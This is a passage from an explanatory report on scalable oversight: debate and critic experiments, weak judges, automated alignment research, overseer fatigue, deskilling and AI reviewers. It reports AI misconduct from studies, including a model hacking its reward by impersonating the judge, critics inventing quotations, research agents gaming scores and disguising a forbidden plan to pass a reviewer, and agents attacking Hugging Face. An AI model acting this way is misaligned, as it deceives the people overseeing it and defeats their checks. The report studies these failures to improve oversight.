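People did much better in an earlier experiment. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, asked questions about science-fiction stories that the debaters could read and the judges could not. Each question had two possible answers. The debaters could quote from the story, and software marked each quotation as genuine only if it matched the text. These are the percentages of questions that the judges answered correctly:

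| What the judge had | Human judges | Model judges |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Only the question and the two answers | 60% | 48% |
| Consultancy | 78% | 54% |
| Debate | 88% | 76% |

A model judge that could read the story scored 92.5 per cent, so debate closed more than half of the gap between a judge with no help and one with the full text.

Khan and colleagues also made the debaters more persuasive, for example by generating up to 16 versions of an argument and using the one that another model predicted the judge would prefer. Judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as consultants did. This is the most encouraging result for debate, because a developer who doesn't know the right answers can still measure how often a model persuades judges. It suggests that, on this task at least, training models to win debates would also help judges reach the right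 answers.

Much of the success probably came from the quotations. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without verified quotations, a debater with the wrong answer could invent a different story. Carro's judges had no source text, so they had to weigh one assertion against another. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks, and less when the judge has to give up an existing belief. Khan's judges were also better prepared. They had weeks of practice, and the researchers kept only 21 of the original 30.

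### Models as judges

Experiments with human judges are slow and expensive, so most studies use a weaker model as the judge. Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind did this in 2024 on a wide range of tasks, including mathematics, programming and logic. Debate generally beat consultancy, but whether it beat letting the judge answer directly depended on the task. It helped when the debaters had a text the judge couldn't see. When the judge could see everything, the results were mixed. Carro and colleagues note that debate could reduce accuracy if the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model.

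Carro's own model judges also gave mixed results. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent after it read the debates, while that of Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3 to 47.5. Many of the models probably knew the facts from training, so the debates could add little and could easily mislead them.

Using several copies of the same model as a jury did not solve the problem. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, a lone correct judge gave up its view during discussion 26 per cent of the time, while a lone mistaken judge corrected its view only 18 per cent of the time. Panels of seven judges drawn from different models improved through discussion, from 58.3 to 64.3 per cent. Those judges also had different invented personalities, so it's unclear whether the mix of models caused the improvement.

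A simpler method than debate is to have a second model criticise the first one's work. In 2024 OpenAI trained models to find faults in computer code and gave their critiques to human reviewers. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) cites this work as evidence that such critiques help people find flaws, although the models sometimes report problems that do not exist.

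Elasky and colleagues then tested when a critic helps a weaker model judge a stronger one. One copy of a strong model solved a problem and defended its solution, another copy acted as the critic and decided whether to agree, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. They compared this with consultancy, the same setup without the critic. The judge could see the whole problem, so it was at a disadvantage only in ability. The problems came from programming contests and from ARC-AGI-2, the predecessor of the game-based test that Astra mastered.

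The last column below shows how many points the critic added to the judge's score. The score gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge that approves everything does badly.

| Stronger model and judge | Problems the stronger model solves alone | Problems the judge solves alone | Gain from the critic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 (puzzles) | 60.5% | 28.8% | 15.7 |
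| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash (puzzles) | 62.5% | 12.5% | 14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B (code) | 73.7% | 65.2% | 14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B (code) | 67.7% | 59.0% | 1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B (code) | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 |

The bottom two gains are too small to distinguish from zero. A wide gap in problem-solving ability did not guarantee a benefit, as the last row shows. For the judge to benefit, according to Elasky and colleagues, the critic had to be better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge had to check the critic's claims. In the two pairs that did not benefit, the critic was no better at this than the judge, and the judge checked much less itself once it had a critique.

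Where the critic helped, it mainly stopped the judge from approving wrong solutions. Letting the two sides reply to each other made no measurable difference, so a single independent critique provided most of the benefit without those replies. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but a developer could test both conditions before relying on a critic.

### Training a model under a weaker judge

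A judge's errors matter more during training, because the model learns from them. In 2023 Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI studied this by training strong models on answers from weaker ones, mistakes included. The strong models usually ended up better than their teachers. They had already learned a great deal from their original training text, and the weak model's answers seemed to show them which task to do more than how to do it. Burns and colleagues measured success as the share of the performance gap that the strong model recovered:

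(*W* − *T*) / (*C* − *T*)

*T* is the weak teacher's score, *W* is the strong model's score after learning from the teacher, and *C* is its score after learning from correct answers. A result of 0 means the strong model only matches its teacher, while 1 means it does as well as it would have after learning from correct answers. The method worked much less well for predicting which chatbot answers people would prefer. It could also fail if a strong model learned to reproduce its teacher's mistakes, which is more likely when those mistakes follow a pattern.

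In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class to solve competition-style mathematics problems. Its only reward came from a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which judged whether each answer was right. The researchers knew the true answers but used them only to measure the results.

Without a critic, the model soon learned to exploit the judge, a problem known as reward hacking. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. By the time training was 30 per cent complete, it was inserting comments that impersonated the judge in about 90 per cent of cases. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. Training on human approval can likewise make a model's wrong answers more convincing to the people who evaluate them.

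In the debate version, the same model also learned to act as a critic. If the judge gave the solution a reward of *r*, the critic received 1 − *r*, so it gained by persuading the judge that the solution was wrong. Accuracy peaked at 74.7 per cent, compared with 72.6 per cent without the critic and 77.3 per cent when the researchers rewarded the model for matching the true answers. With the model trained without a critic as the starting point, debate recovered

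(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 45%

of the gap. The gain is only two points, but accuracy also stayed near its peak as training continued. On a real task with no answer key, developers wouldn't know when accuracy had peaked, so they couldn't simply stop training at the best moment.

The critic learned from its reward to attack correct solutions, even when one version of its instructions told it to confirm them. In early trials without a word limit, critiques grew long and the critic won almost every time, because the judge favoured long arguments. Kenton and colleagues solved this by limiting critiques to 150 words, but they believe that debaters will normally learn to exploit the judge during training unless developers restrict them. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations and the judge often believed them. Letting the solver reply partly made up for the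 judge's weakness.

A further experiment points to a limit on what debate can achieve, because a system can recognise the truth and still struggle to convince a weaker judge of it. The researchers rewarded a critic for convincing the judge of the truth about a solution, whether the solution was right or wrong, and the critic improved only slowly. When they instead trained it to label solutions as correct or incorrect, it learned to do so accurately.

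### Predicting success from the capability gap

The experiments so far each tested a few pairs of judges and systems. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to predict how often oversight would succeed as the gap in strength between judge and system widened. They had language models of different strengths play four games, each with an overseer and an opponent. In Mafia, five villagers try to identify a hidden enemy. In Debate, a judge tries to choose the correct side. In Backdoor Code, an inspector looks for a deliberate fault in a program, and in Wargames, a monitor tries to keep a simulated AI from escaping.

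From the results, they gave each model a rating as an overseer and another as an opponent, using the Elo system from chess. If the overseer's rating in a game is *G* and the opponent's is *H*, the probability that the overseer wins is

1 / (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400))

With equal ratings the overseer wins half the time, and with a deficit of 400 points it wins 9 per cent of the time.

They then related these ratings to general ability, which they measured with Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. Their model assumes that below some level of ability *g*₁, a system is too weak for extra ability to matter. Above a higher level *g*₂, it already plays as well as the game allows. Between the two, its rating in the game rises in a straight line:

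*E*(*g*) = *E*₁ + *α*(*g* − *g*₁)

*E*₁ is the rating at the lower level, and the slope *α* is how much each point of general ability adds to the rating in that game. Oversight gets harder as systems improve if the slope is steeper for opponents than for overseers, as it was in Backdoor Code. In Debate, judges improved with general ability while debaters hardly changed, which favours the overseer.

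Engels and colleagues used these lines to study oversight in stages. A trusted weak model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next, and so on. Smaller gaps make each stage easier, but every stage has to succeed. For a total gap of 400 points in general ability, with the best number of stages for each game, the model predicts these success rates:

| Game | Predicted success of oversight |
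| --- | --- |
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

The predicted rate for debate is hardly better than guessing, because a judge who picks a side at random is right 50 per cent of the time. That baseline makes debate appear to do far better than the others.

These percentages are weak evidence about any real system. The games are simple, no people took part, and the models behaved badly only because their instructions told them to. In Backdoor Code, stronger models did better because more of their faulty programs worked as intended, though those programs were no harder to detect. The method is more useful than the percentages because it lets a developer measure whether overseers or opponents benefit more from extra ability, and estimate how quickly a given form of oversight will fail.

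### A gap in knowledge or in reasoning?

The supervision experiments with people mostly tested a gap in knowledge. Khan's judges could reason about a story once they saw the right quotation. A quotation would not have helped Halford's participants with a graph of five interacting variables. A debater might have helped by breaking the problem into parts, but not if the answer depended on how all five variables interacted. None of the supervision experiments discussed here tested people on problems of that kind.

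Model judges have faced something closer to a gap in reasoning ability. Gemini 3 Flash could solve only an eighth of the puzzles on its own, but a critic made it considerably better at judging a stronger model's solutions. However, a critic can point to a square that breaks a puzzle's pattern, or to an input that makes a program fail, and the judge can check it. Flaws in a research plan or a policy are rarely so easy to demonstrate. Kenton's judge could also solve about 67 per cent of the problems itself, not far below the 75 per cent reached by the model it supervised, which was trained with debate.

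The debates were also short, at most 900 words in Khan's tests and 600 in Carro's. Approving something as large as the Bun rewrite would require many separate judgments. If ten independent judgments are each right 88 per cent of the time, as Khan's human judges were, all ten are right only 28 per cent of the time.

The human judges also didn't face a system with aims of its own. The experimenters told the debaters which answer to defend, and Khan and colleagues note that training had made their models tend towards honesty. Engels and colleagues add that advanced debaters might cooperate to deceive the judge. The results give some reason to use debate and critics for questions with evidence a judge can verify, but they don't show that people can supervise systems that reason much better than people do.

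### AI systems that do the research

Some developers hope AI can help solve the problem. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) proposes using language models in alignment research, which tries to make AI systems, including those smarter than people, behave as people intend. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* reports that AI agents have already outperformed human researchers on the problem Burns studied, which is how to train a strong model with only a weaker model's supervision.

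*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) extended this approach to ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, flattery of the user and invented claims. For each, five Claude Opus 4.8 agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed a way to train a small model, saw how the model scored on several safety benchmarks and tried again. They could not use a stronger model's answers as training data, and a method failed if it significantly reduced the small model's general abilities.

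The agents found methods that reduced all ten problems. The improvements also appeared on safety benchmarks the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large.

To compare the agents with people, Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers who had worked in AI safety for an average of 2.5 years. The ideas covered seven of the ten problems, and on all seven the agents' best method beat the best human idea after an average of 6.4 hours. For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap between the original model and a perfect score, and the human researchers closed 20 per cent.

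Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison. Each person had up to eight hours to develop an idea but could not test it, see a score or revise it, while the agents could do all three repeatedly. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 scores, some of which were high partly by luck. If 150 equally good methods had scores that varied randomly around the same true value, the highest would on average be about 2.6 standard deviations above it. The study shows that the agents can search through many ideas cheaply, at about $4 an hour each, but not that they have better ideas than experienced researchers. A fair test would let people run experiments and improve their methods too.

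The agents also needed supervision, as a monitoring system found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of them, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance. In others, agents built training data that imitated the benchmark, or disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the automated reviewer. The monitor caught no cheating in the methods that Chen and colleagues reported as the best for a problem. But Claude Opus 4.8 also confirmed the suspected cases, so the agents and the monitor may have shared some blind spots.

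A smaller experiment came closer to having a weaker system supervise a stronger one. Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 prepare training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet had most of its safety training. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65 per cent on a set of simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, compared with 72 per cent for the released version. Sonnet had used the same kind of test to choose between its attempts, so the result doesn't show that the two versions would be similarly safe elsewhere.

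All of this depended on benchmarks that could measure the bad behaviour. For a new kind of failure, the agents would have no score to improve, so people would have to judge their work directly. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that automated alignment research could look convincing yet contain systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice. Developers would then wrongly believe that they had made the next system safe.

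## What happens to people who watch, approve or rely on faster systems?

The judges in the supervision experiments gave their full attention to one question at a time, but people who oversee AI at work may spend hours watching a system that almost never fails, or approve its requests dozens of times a day. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, examined the same situation in automated process plants and aircraft. She argued that as an automatic system becomes more advanced, its human operator may matter more but be less prepared to step in.

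Operators who rarely control a plant by hand lose skill. A skilled operator brings a process smoothly to a new setting with a few actions, while a novice overshoots and has to correct. After years of watching a screen, a skilled operator may be a novice again, and will have to take over just when something unusual has gone wrong. Knowledge fades too, because people best remember what they use often. Operators also need to know what the process is doing when they take over. Bainbridge mentions that manual operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for this, which is impossible for someone who has to step in within seconds.

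Bainbridge thought checking an automatic system was just as difficult, and called it "an impossible task". Engineers install the system because it decides faster than a person and takes more into account, then ask a person to check its decisions. That person can't follow the decisions in real time and can judge only whether the results seem acceptable. If human judgement wasn't good enough to make the decisions, it may not be good enough to check them either.

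She also pointed out that the first automated plants relied on operators who had learned by running them manually, and that later generations would lack those skills. The most reliable systems might therefore need the most spending on training. She suggested that operators take manual control for a short period in every shift or practise on a simulator.

### Watching, trusting and approving

Bainbridge offered few measurements, but other researchers have measured several of these effects separately. She claimed that nobody can watch an uneventful display effectively for more than about half an hour, citing Norman Mackworth's research on vigilance, the ability to stay alert for rare signals. In the 1940s, his volunteers watched a pointer that moved around a blank dial in small steps, one per second, and pressed a key whenever it took a double step. They missed about 16 per cent of the double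 steps in the first half hour and about 26 per cent in the second. Their performance hardly changed for the rest of the two-hour session. Bainbridge therefore overstated the problem, since the volunteers were still catching nearly three-quarters of the signals at the end, though they would be missing far too many if each signal meant a serious fault.

Even an alert person may accept a machine's suggestion when it is wrong, a tendency called automation bias. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms, and showed them suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The radiologists chose the correct category about 80 per cent of the time when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the least experienced were correct 20 per cent of the time and the most experienced 46 per cent.

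People who leave decisions to a machine can also lose situation awareness, their grasp of what is happening and what it implies. In 1995 Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris gave people a simulated navigation task with different amounts of automation, then made the automation fail. Participants who had relied on full automation took longer to make their next decision than those who had worked by hand. They noticed the relevant information about as well as the manual group but understood less of what it meant.

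Approval fatigue occurs when people receive so many requests that they stop paying attention to what they approve. Most of the evidence for it among users of AI agents is self-reported, but hospitals and clinics have a similar problem with software alerts. Jessica Ancker and colleagues studied 112 primary care clinicians and reported in 2017 that the likelihood of accepting a reminder fell by 30 per cent with each additional reminder during a patient's visit. This may be partly because some of the extra reminders were less useful. The clinicians dismissed alerts, while tired users of AI agents approve requests, but both are the easiest way to clear the screen.

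### Why AI agents overload their overseers

Mitchell and colleagues argue that agents combine all these problems. They argue this in a position paper, which draws on other people's research and reports no new experiment. Two of the three work at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the third works at the research institute Data & Society.

People who use an AI agent to get work done also have to decide whether each of its actions is safe. A programmer who wants a feature finished, for example, has a reason to rush those decisions. To judge an action well, they would need to remember the agent's plan, what it has done so far and which tools it is using, and then work out what the next step might cause. This is a heavy load for human working memory, particularly when the information is spread across several screens and keeps changing.

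People cope by taking shortcuts. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers assumed that an agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests. These shortcuts usually work, but the regressions in the Bun rewrite all got past the tests.

According to METR, about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files around the time some of them attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. One person spending a minute on each would need about 1,170 hours, or 29 working weeks, to read them all. A minute is long enough to read about 240 words at normal speed, with no time left to think about them. Finishing in three days of eight-hour shifts would take 49 people. Each would see only about 2 per cent of the messages, so someone would still have to notice when a message in one person's share explained a message in another's.

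Mitchell and colleagues claim that overseeing agents damages the skills oversight requires. When people hand over tasks, they have fewer occasions to look for evidence or consider other explanations, and beginners may never become expert enough to supervise. The research they cite mostly concerns people who used AI for their own work, such as writing essays, rather than people who supervised it. It makes their claim plausible but doesn't establish how much skill overseers lose or how quickly.

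They also describe how the damage could spread to the systems themselves. A tired overseer might approve a plan because its summary sounds confident. If the developer counts that approval as a success and trains on it, the next version of the agent will write more confident summaries that are easier to skim, and its overseers will look even less closely. This can happen without anyone intending it. The model judge in Kenton and colleagues' experiment became more superficial in a similar way, but no one has yet shown that this happens with human overseers of agents.

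Their remedies address different parts of the problem:

| Problem | Proposed remedies |
| --- | --- |
| Accepting suggestions too readily | Overseers record their own decision before they see the agent's |
| Too many requests | Developers define what the agent may do without asking, group related actions into one review, and let software check whatever needs no judgement |
| Fading attention | Employers enforce breaks, rotate people between tasks and share long jobs between several overseers |
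| Fading skill | Overseers regularly do the work without AI |
| Pressure to approve | Employers drop targets for the amount of output, and choose overseers who don't gain from approval |
| Lapses that nobody notices | Employers plant known errors in the agent's output and check whether the overseer catches them |

The planted errors seem especially useful because they directly measure whether oversight is working. Bainbridge warned against making the computer fail more often to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. Employers would therefore have to plant errors sparingly. Tracking how overseers work is also a form of workplace surveillance, as Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge. The first remedy in the table takes a lot of effort, because an overseer who works out an answer before seeing the agent's does much of the work that the agent was supposed to save. It suits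 a few important decisions, but could not have helped with 70,000 messages.

One of the three objections Mitchell and colleagues answer is that the effects are modest and people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, while an agent asks for permission to act, which requires the user to keep track of a plan as it unfolds. They add that agents are improving too fast for people to adapt. This reply is only partly convincing, because their evidence for lasting harm is mostly users' own accounts and early measurements of brain activity.

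Better explanations and records would help but would not solve the problem. People rarely study explanations closely, and an explanation can be wrong or make people trust a system too much. Tired people also still need breaks, however well the screen is designed.

Some people also expect oversight to become unnecessary once developers can make AI systems reliably do what people want. Mitchell and colleagues answer that nobody has shown developers can do this, and that training on users' preferences won't work if users prefer fluent, agreeable answers that make them less careful.

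### When code arrives faster than people can review it

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed review at a medium-sized software company for 28 months. In June 2025 the company's head of technology told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year. He measured output in merged pull requests. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues can review before someone merges it into the main code.

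A study by He and colleagues covered 196,212 pull requests from 802 developers. Among the 564 who were active for at least three months, the average rose from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. The researchers compared developers who used AI with colleagues in the same months and attributed only part of the rise to AI, an increase of about 1.5 times. The typical pull request also grew, from 35 changed lines to 61.

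Total volume rose to 3.1 times its earlier level because the company also had more active developers. The number of people reviewing rose only 1.5 times. This is how the treatment of pull requests changed:

| Share of pull requests | Earlier | By the end |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | about 19% | about 84% |
| Commented on by a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
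| Approved by a person without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Merged | 91% | 85% |

The total number of pull requests more than tripled, and the number that no person reviewed rose roughly ninefold. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but the number they approved without comment about doubled.

He and colleagues describe the merge rate as essentially flat, although it fell by six percentage points. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change did not rise. Neither figure is a good measure of review quality. If reviewers become more lenient, bad changes get merged along with good ones and the merge rate stays high. Developers undo a change only after someone notices a problem and decides that removing the change is the best fix. Neither figure captures undiscovered security holes or code that will be hard to modify in two years. The results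 are evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, and He and colleagues claim no more than that.

The silent approvals look like approval fatigue, but reviewers may have read the code carefully and found nothing wrong, or an AI tool may already have pointed out the faults. Nobody measured how long reviewers looked or what they missed. There is also some evidence against fatigue. When the researchers compared pull requests by the same author in the same month and allowed for size, those marked as written by AI received about 9 per cent more human comments and took about 20 per cent longer to merge after the first human review. When people did comment on AI-written code, they seem to have looked at it at least as carefully as other code, but they commented on a much smaller share of the total.

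The company was also an unusually favourable case, with an unlimited budget for AI tools and many new projects. Evidence from open-source software, which volunteers often maintain, is also mixed. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that most pull requests written by people with AI were closed without an explicit review. Contributors who did not own the code they were changing got approval faster, and with less scrutiny, than even core members of the project. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers took 11.8 per cent more rounds to review AI-written code than human-written code. Both findings could be true if reviewers let much AI-written code through unexamined and spend more rounds on the code they do examine.

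### Do people lose the skill?

The best-known evidence that AI erodes professional skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. One aim is to find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI tools mark suspicious areas on the screen. In a combined analysis of 20 randomised trials, these tools raised the share of examinations in which doctors found an adenoma by about eight percentage points.

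In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied how doctors performed without AI after they had started using it. Four Polish centres introduced AI in late 2021 and switched it on or off depending on the date. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those in the three months after. The 19 doctors, who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients before (28.4 per cent) and in 145 of 648 after (22.4 per cent). At the earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more patients in the second period.

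This was an observational study, so something other than AI may have caused the drop. The later patients were slightly younger, and younger people have fewer adenomas, but the drop remained when the researchers adjusted for age and sex. In comments published by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London pointed out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after AI arrived, so the doctors may have been overworked. That count leaves out the first 100 examinations at each centre after the change, which strengthens his objection. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, suggests seasonal variation as another possible cause. It is also unclear how much harm the drop did, since the average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, found per examination hardly changed.

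A later trial in Norway did not find the same loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations in three phases. These are the shares of examinations in which the doctors found at least one polyp (a growth that may or may not be an adenoma) of 5 mm or more:

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
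| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Less experienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The tool helped the less experienced doctors while they had it, and neither group did significantly worse afterwards than before. However, the less experienced doctors were still learning, and their last phase came on average 17 months after their first, so ordinary practice could have hidden a loss of skill. Some of them also did very few examinations in that last phase.

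The two studies don't contradict each other, because the Polish doctors were alternating between days with and without AI, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the drop in Poland may have been an effect that disappears once people stop using the tool. If so, the doctors may have become less watchful on days without AI while keeping their underlying skill. That would be easier to reverse than a loss of skill, but it would still be a problem for a hospital whose AI tool failed without warning. Pedersen and colleagues also describe a third study, by Okumura and colleagues, in which detection without AI held up over three years of use. It has the same weakness as the Norwegian trial, which is that doctors may have improved with practice over such a long period.

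Doctors may lose skills lastingly, but these three studies don't prove it. All three concern one visual task with a tool that highlights parts of an image. The results may not apply to programmers who no longer write code or analysts who no longer draft reports, because they give up much more of the original work.

### Do people and AI do better together?

Keeping a person involved makes most sense if the person and the system together do better than either would alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. To compare different kinds of task, they used a standardised difference called Hedges' *g*, which, apart from a correction for small samples, is

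*g* = (average score of the team − average score of the comparison) / *s*

where *s* is the typical spread of scores. Teams of people and AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23).

Results varied widely around the average. When people chose between fixed options, teams did worse than the better partner alone (*g* = −0.27). When they created something, such as a text or an image, teams did better (*g* = 0.19), but this gain is based on only 34 results and could be due to chance. Results depended more on which partner was better at the task. Teams beat both partners when people were better than the AI (*g* = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54).

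Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that used the same design for different tasks, with AI systems of equal accuracy:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

One suggested explanation is that people who are good at a task can also tell when to trust the machine. The participants could recognise birds, so they caught many of the AI's mistakes. They were hardly better than chance at spotting fake reviews, and for every 100 reviews they changed about four more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right. If this explanation is correct, human checking helps least where AI has overtaken people.

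Most of these experiments used older AI systems that only made predictions. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the loss disappeared when the analysis included only studies from 2022 and 2023, but newer evidence does not suggest that the problem is fading. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and analyse experiments with generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. By 26 October they had 1,955 results from 420 papers. Teams again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) and worse than the better partner (*g* = −0.35).

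The second figure comes from only 171 results, because most experiments never tested the AI alone. The agents may also have misread some papers, and the researchers themselves checked only 30 papers at each stage. Still, the two analyses share almost no studies and show the same overall pattern. In the newer one, teams did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, although other features of those experiments may explain this.

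A standard result about averaging estimates helps explain why a weaker partner adds so little. Suppose a person and an AI both estimate a quantity, with typical errors *h* and *a*, and neither tends to guess too high or too low. Let *ρ* be the correlation between their errors, which is 1 if they always err together and 0 if their errors are unrelated. If the AI is more accurate, giving the person's estimate some weight improves on the AI alone only if

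*ρ* < *a*/*h*

If an AI's typical error is half a person's, the correlation between their errors has to be below 0.5 for a weighted average of their estimates to be more accurate than the AI's estimate alone. With uncorrelated errors, the best weighted average reduces the AI's typical error by about 11 per cent. If the AI's typical error is a tenth of the person's, the correlation has to be below 0.1, and even uncorrelated errors allow an improvement of only about 0.5 per cent. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) derives its own conditions on how errors must correlate, and finds that current models do not naturally meet them on a range of forecasting benchmarks. Prompting the models to make different errors from people had little effect.

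These calculations and experiments count every error equally, but an overseer's mistakes may do much less harm than the ones they prevent. Someone who wrongly delays ten harmless payments and stops one large fraud has lowered the system's accuracy but may still have saved the bank money. An average score can't show whether a person would catch the rare failure that matters most, so an employer would have to measure that separately, for instance by planting errors.

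## What forms of oversight remain when people cannot check everything?

Planted errors can tell an employer how often overseers miss a fault, but they don't reduce the amount of work to check. When a system produces more than people can read, whoever runs it has to decide which parts of the job people keep. The main options make very different demands on a person:

| Option | What a person has to do | Main weakness |
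| --- | --- | --- |
| Approve each action | Understand every request before it goes ahead | Requests soon outnumber what anyone can consider properly |
| Audit a sample | Judge a small share of the outputs thoroughly | Rare failures escape, and the audit may come too late |
| Supervise AI reviewers | Set the rules, decide flagged cases and test the reviewers | Reviewers may have the same blind spots as the system |
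| Limit permissions and pace in advance | Foresee which powers could do serious harm | Tight limits make the system less useful |
| Withhold deployment | Decide whether the evidence of safety is good enough | Nobody gets the benefits |

Most organisations would combine several forms of oversight. A bank might let an AI agent answer routine letters, have an auditor read some of them each week, and require a person's approval for large payments. Individual approval suits a few important, irreversible decisions, because frequent requests cause approval fatigue.

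### Auditing a sample

Suppose a system makes a serious mistake once in every 1,000 outputs, and a perfect reviewer checks *n* outputs chosen at random. The probability that the sample contains no mistake is 0.999^*n*. For a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one, this probability has to fall to 5 per cent, so

*n* = ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 3,000

If one output in 1,000 contains a mistake, a reviewer who catches half the mistakes will notice one per 2,000 outputs on average. To have a 95% chance of noticing at least one, the reviewer must check about 6,000 outputs. At five minutes each, that would take one person 500 hours, or more than 12 weeks of full-time work.

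Finding no errors in a sample also doesn't rule out rare failures. If a perfect reviewer finds nothing wrong in 3,000 outputs, the failure rate is probably below one in 1,000, but a system that produces a million outputs a day could still make hundreds of serious mistakes daily.

The calculation assumes that future cases will resemble the ones in the sample. A system that checks prescriptions might always fail for patients who take a certain combination of drugs. If one patient in 10,000 takes that combination, a random sample of 3,000 patients has a 74 per cent chance of including none of them. An auditor who checked 20 such patients would find the fault, but only someone who already suspected that combination would select them. Auditors can improve their chances by choosing unusual cases, such as rare diagnoses or very large payments.

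Random sampling works even less well against an opponent who looks for weaknesses, as the ring attack on KataGo showed.

### AI reviewers under human authority

An AI reviewer can read every output and pass the doubtful ones to a person. People keep real authority over this arrangement if they write the rules, decide the flagged cases and can stop the system.

When a reviewer flags actions for a person to judge, the number of false alarms determines whether the person can judge them properly. Suppose an agent takes a million actions, of which 100 are harmful, and the reviewer flags 90 per cent of the harmful actions and 1 per cent of the harmless ones. The person then receives 90 real alarms and about 10,000 false ones. Checking them all at a minute each would take about 168 hours. If the reviewer flagged only 0.01 per cent of the harmless actions, the person would have about 190 cases to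 judge, and nearly half would be harmful.

OpenAI's programming tool Codex has an AI reviewer, Auto-review, that can refuse an agent's actions. OpenAI reports that, on an internal test of computer use, the reviewer reduced the rate of bad outcomes from 22.0 to 4.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but only from 2.4 to 1.8 per cent for GPT-6 Astra. It therefore prevented about 80 per cent of the older model's failures and 25 per cent of the newer one's. The failures that remain in a better model may be the hardest to recognise, although chance could also explain the difference when rates are this low.

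Reviewers also fail together with the systems they review if the two make the same mistakes. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Goel and colleagues measured how similar models' mistakes are. Their measure builds on a simpler one:

*κ* = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Two models agree, in this sense, when both are right or both are wrong about the same case. If each is right 90 per cent of the time and their errors are unrelated, they agree in 82 per cent of cases. If they instead agree in 91 per cent, *κ* is 0.5. Goel and colleagues refine this measure by including whether two models give the same wrong answer and how much probability they assign to each option.

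For two reviewers that each miss a share *m* of faults, with *κ* calculated on those faults, the share that both miss is

*m*² + *κm*(1 − *m*)

If two reviewers each miss 10 per cent of faults and their errors are unrelated, only 1 per cent of faults get past both. If their errors overlap with a *κ* (agreement beyond chance) of 0.5, 5.5 per cent do. With a *κ* of 1, both miss the same 10 per cent, so the second reviewer catches nothing the first missed.

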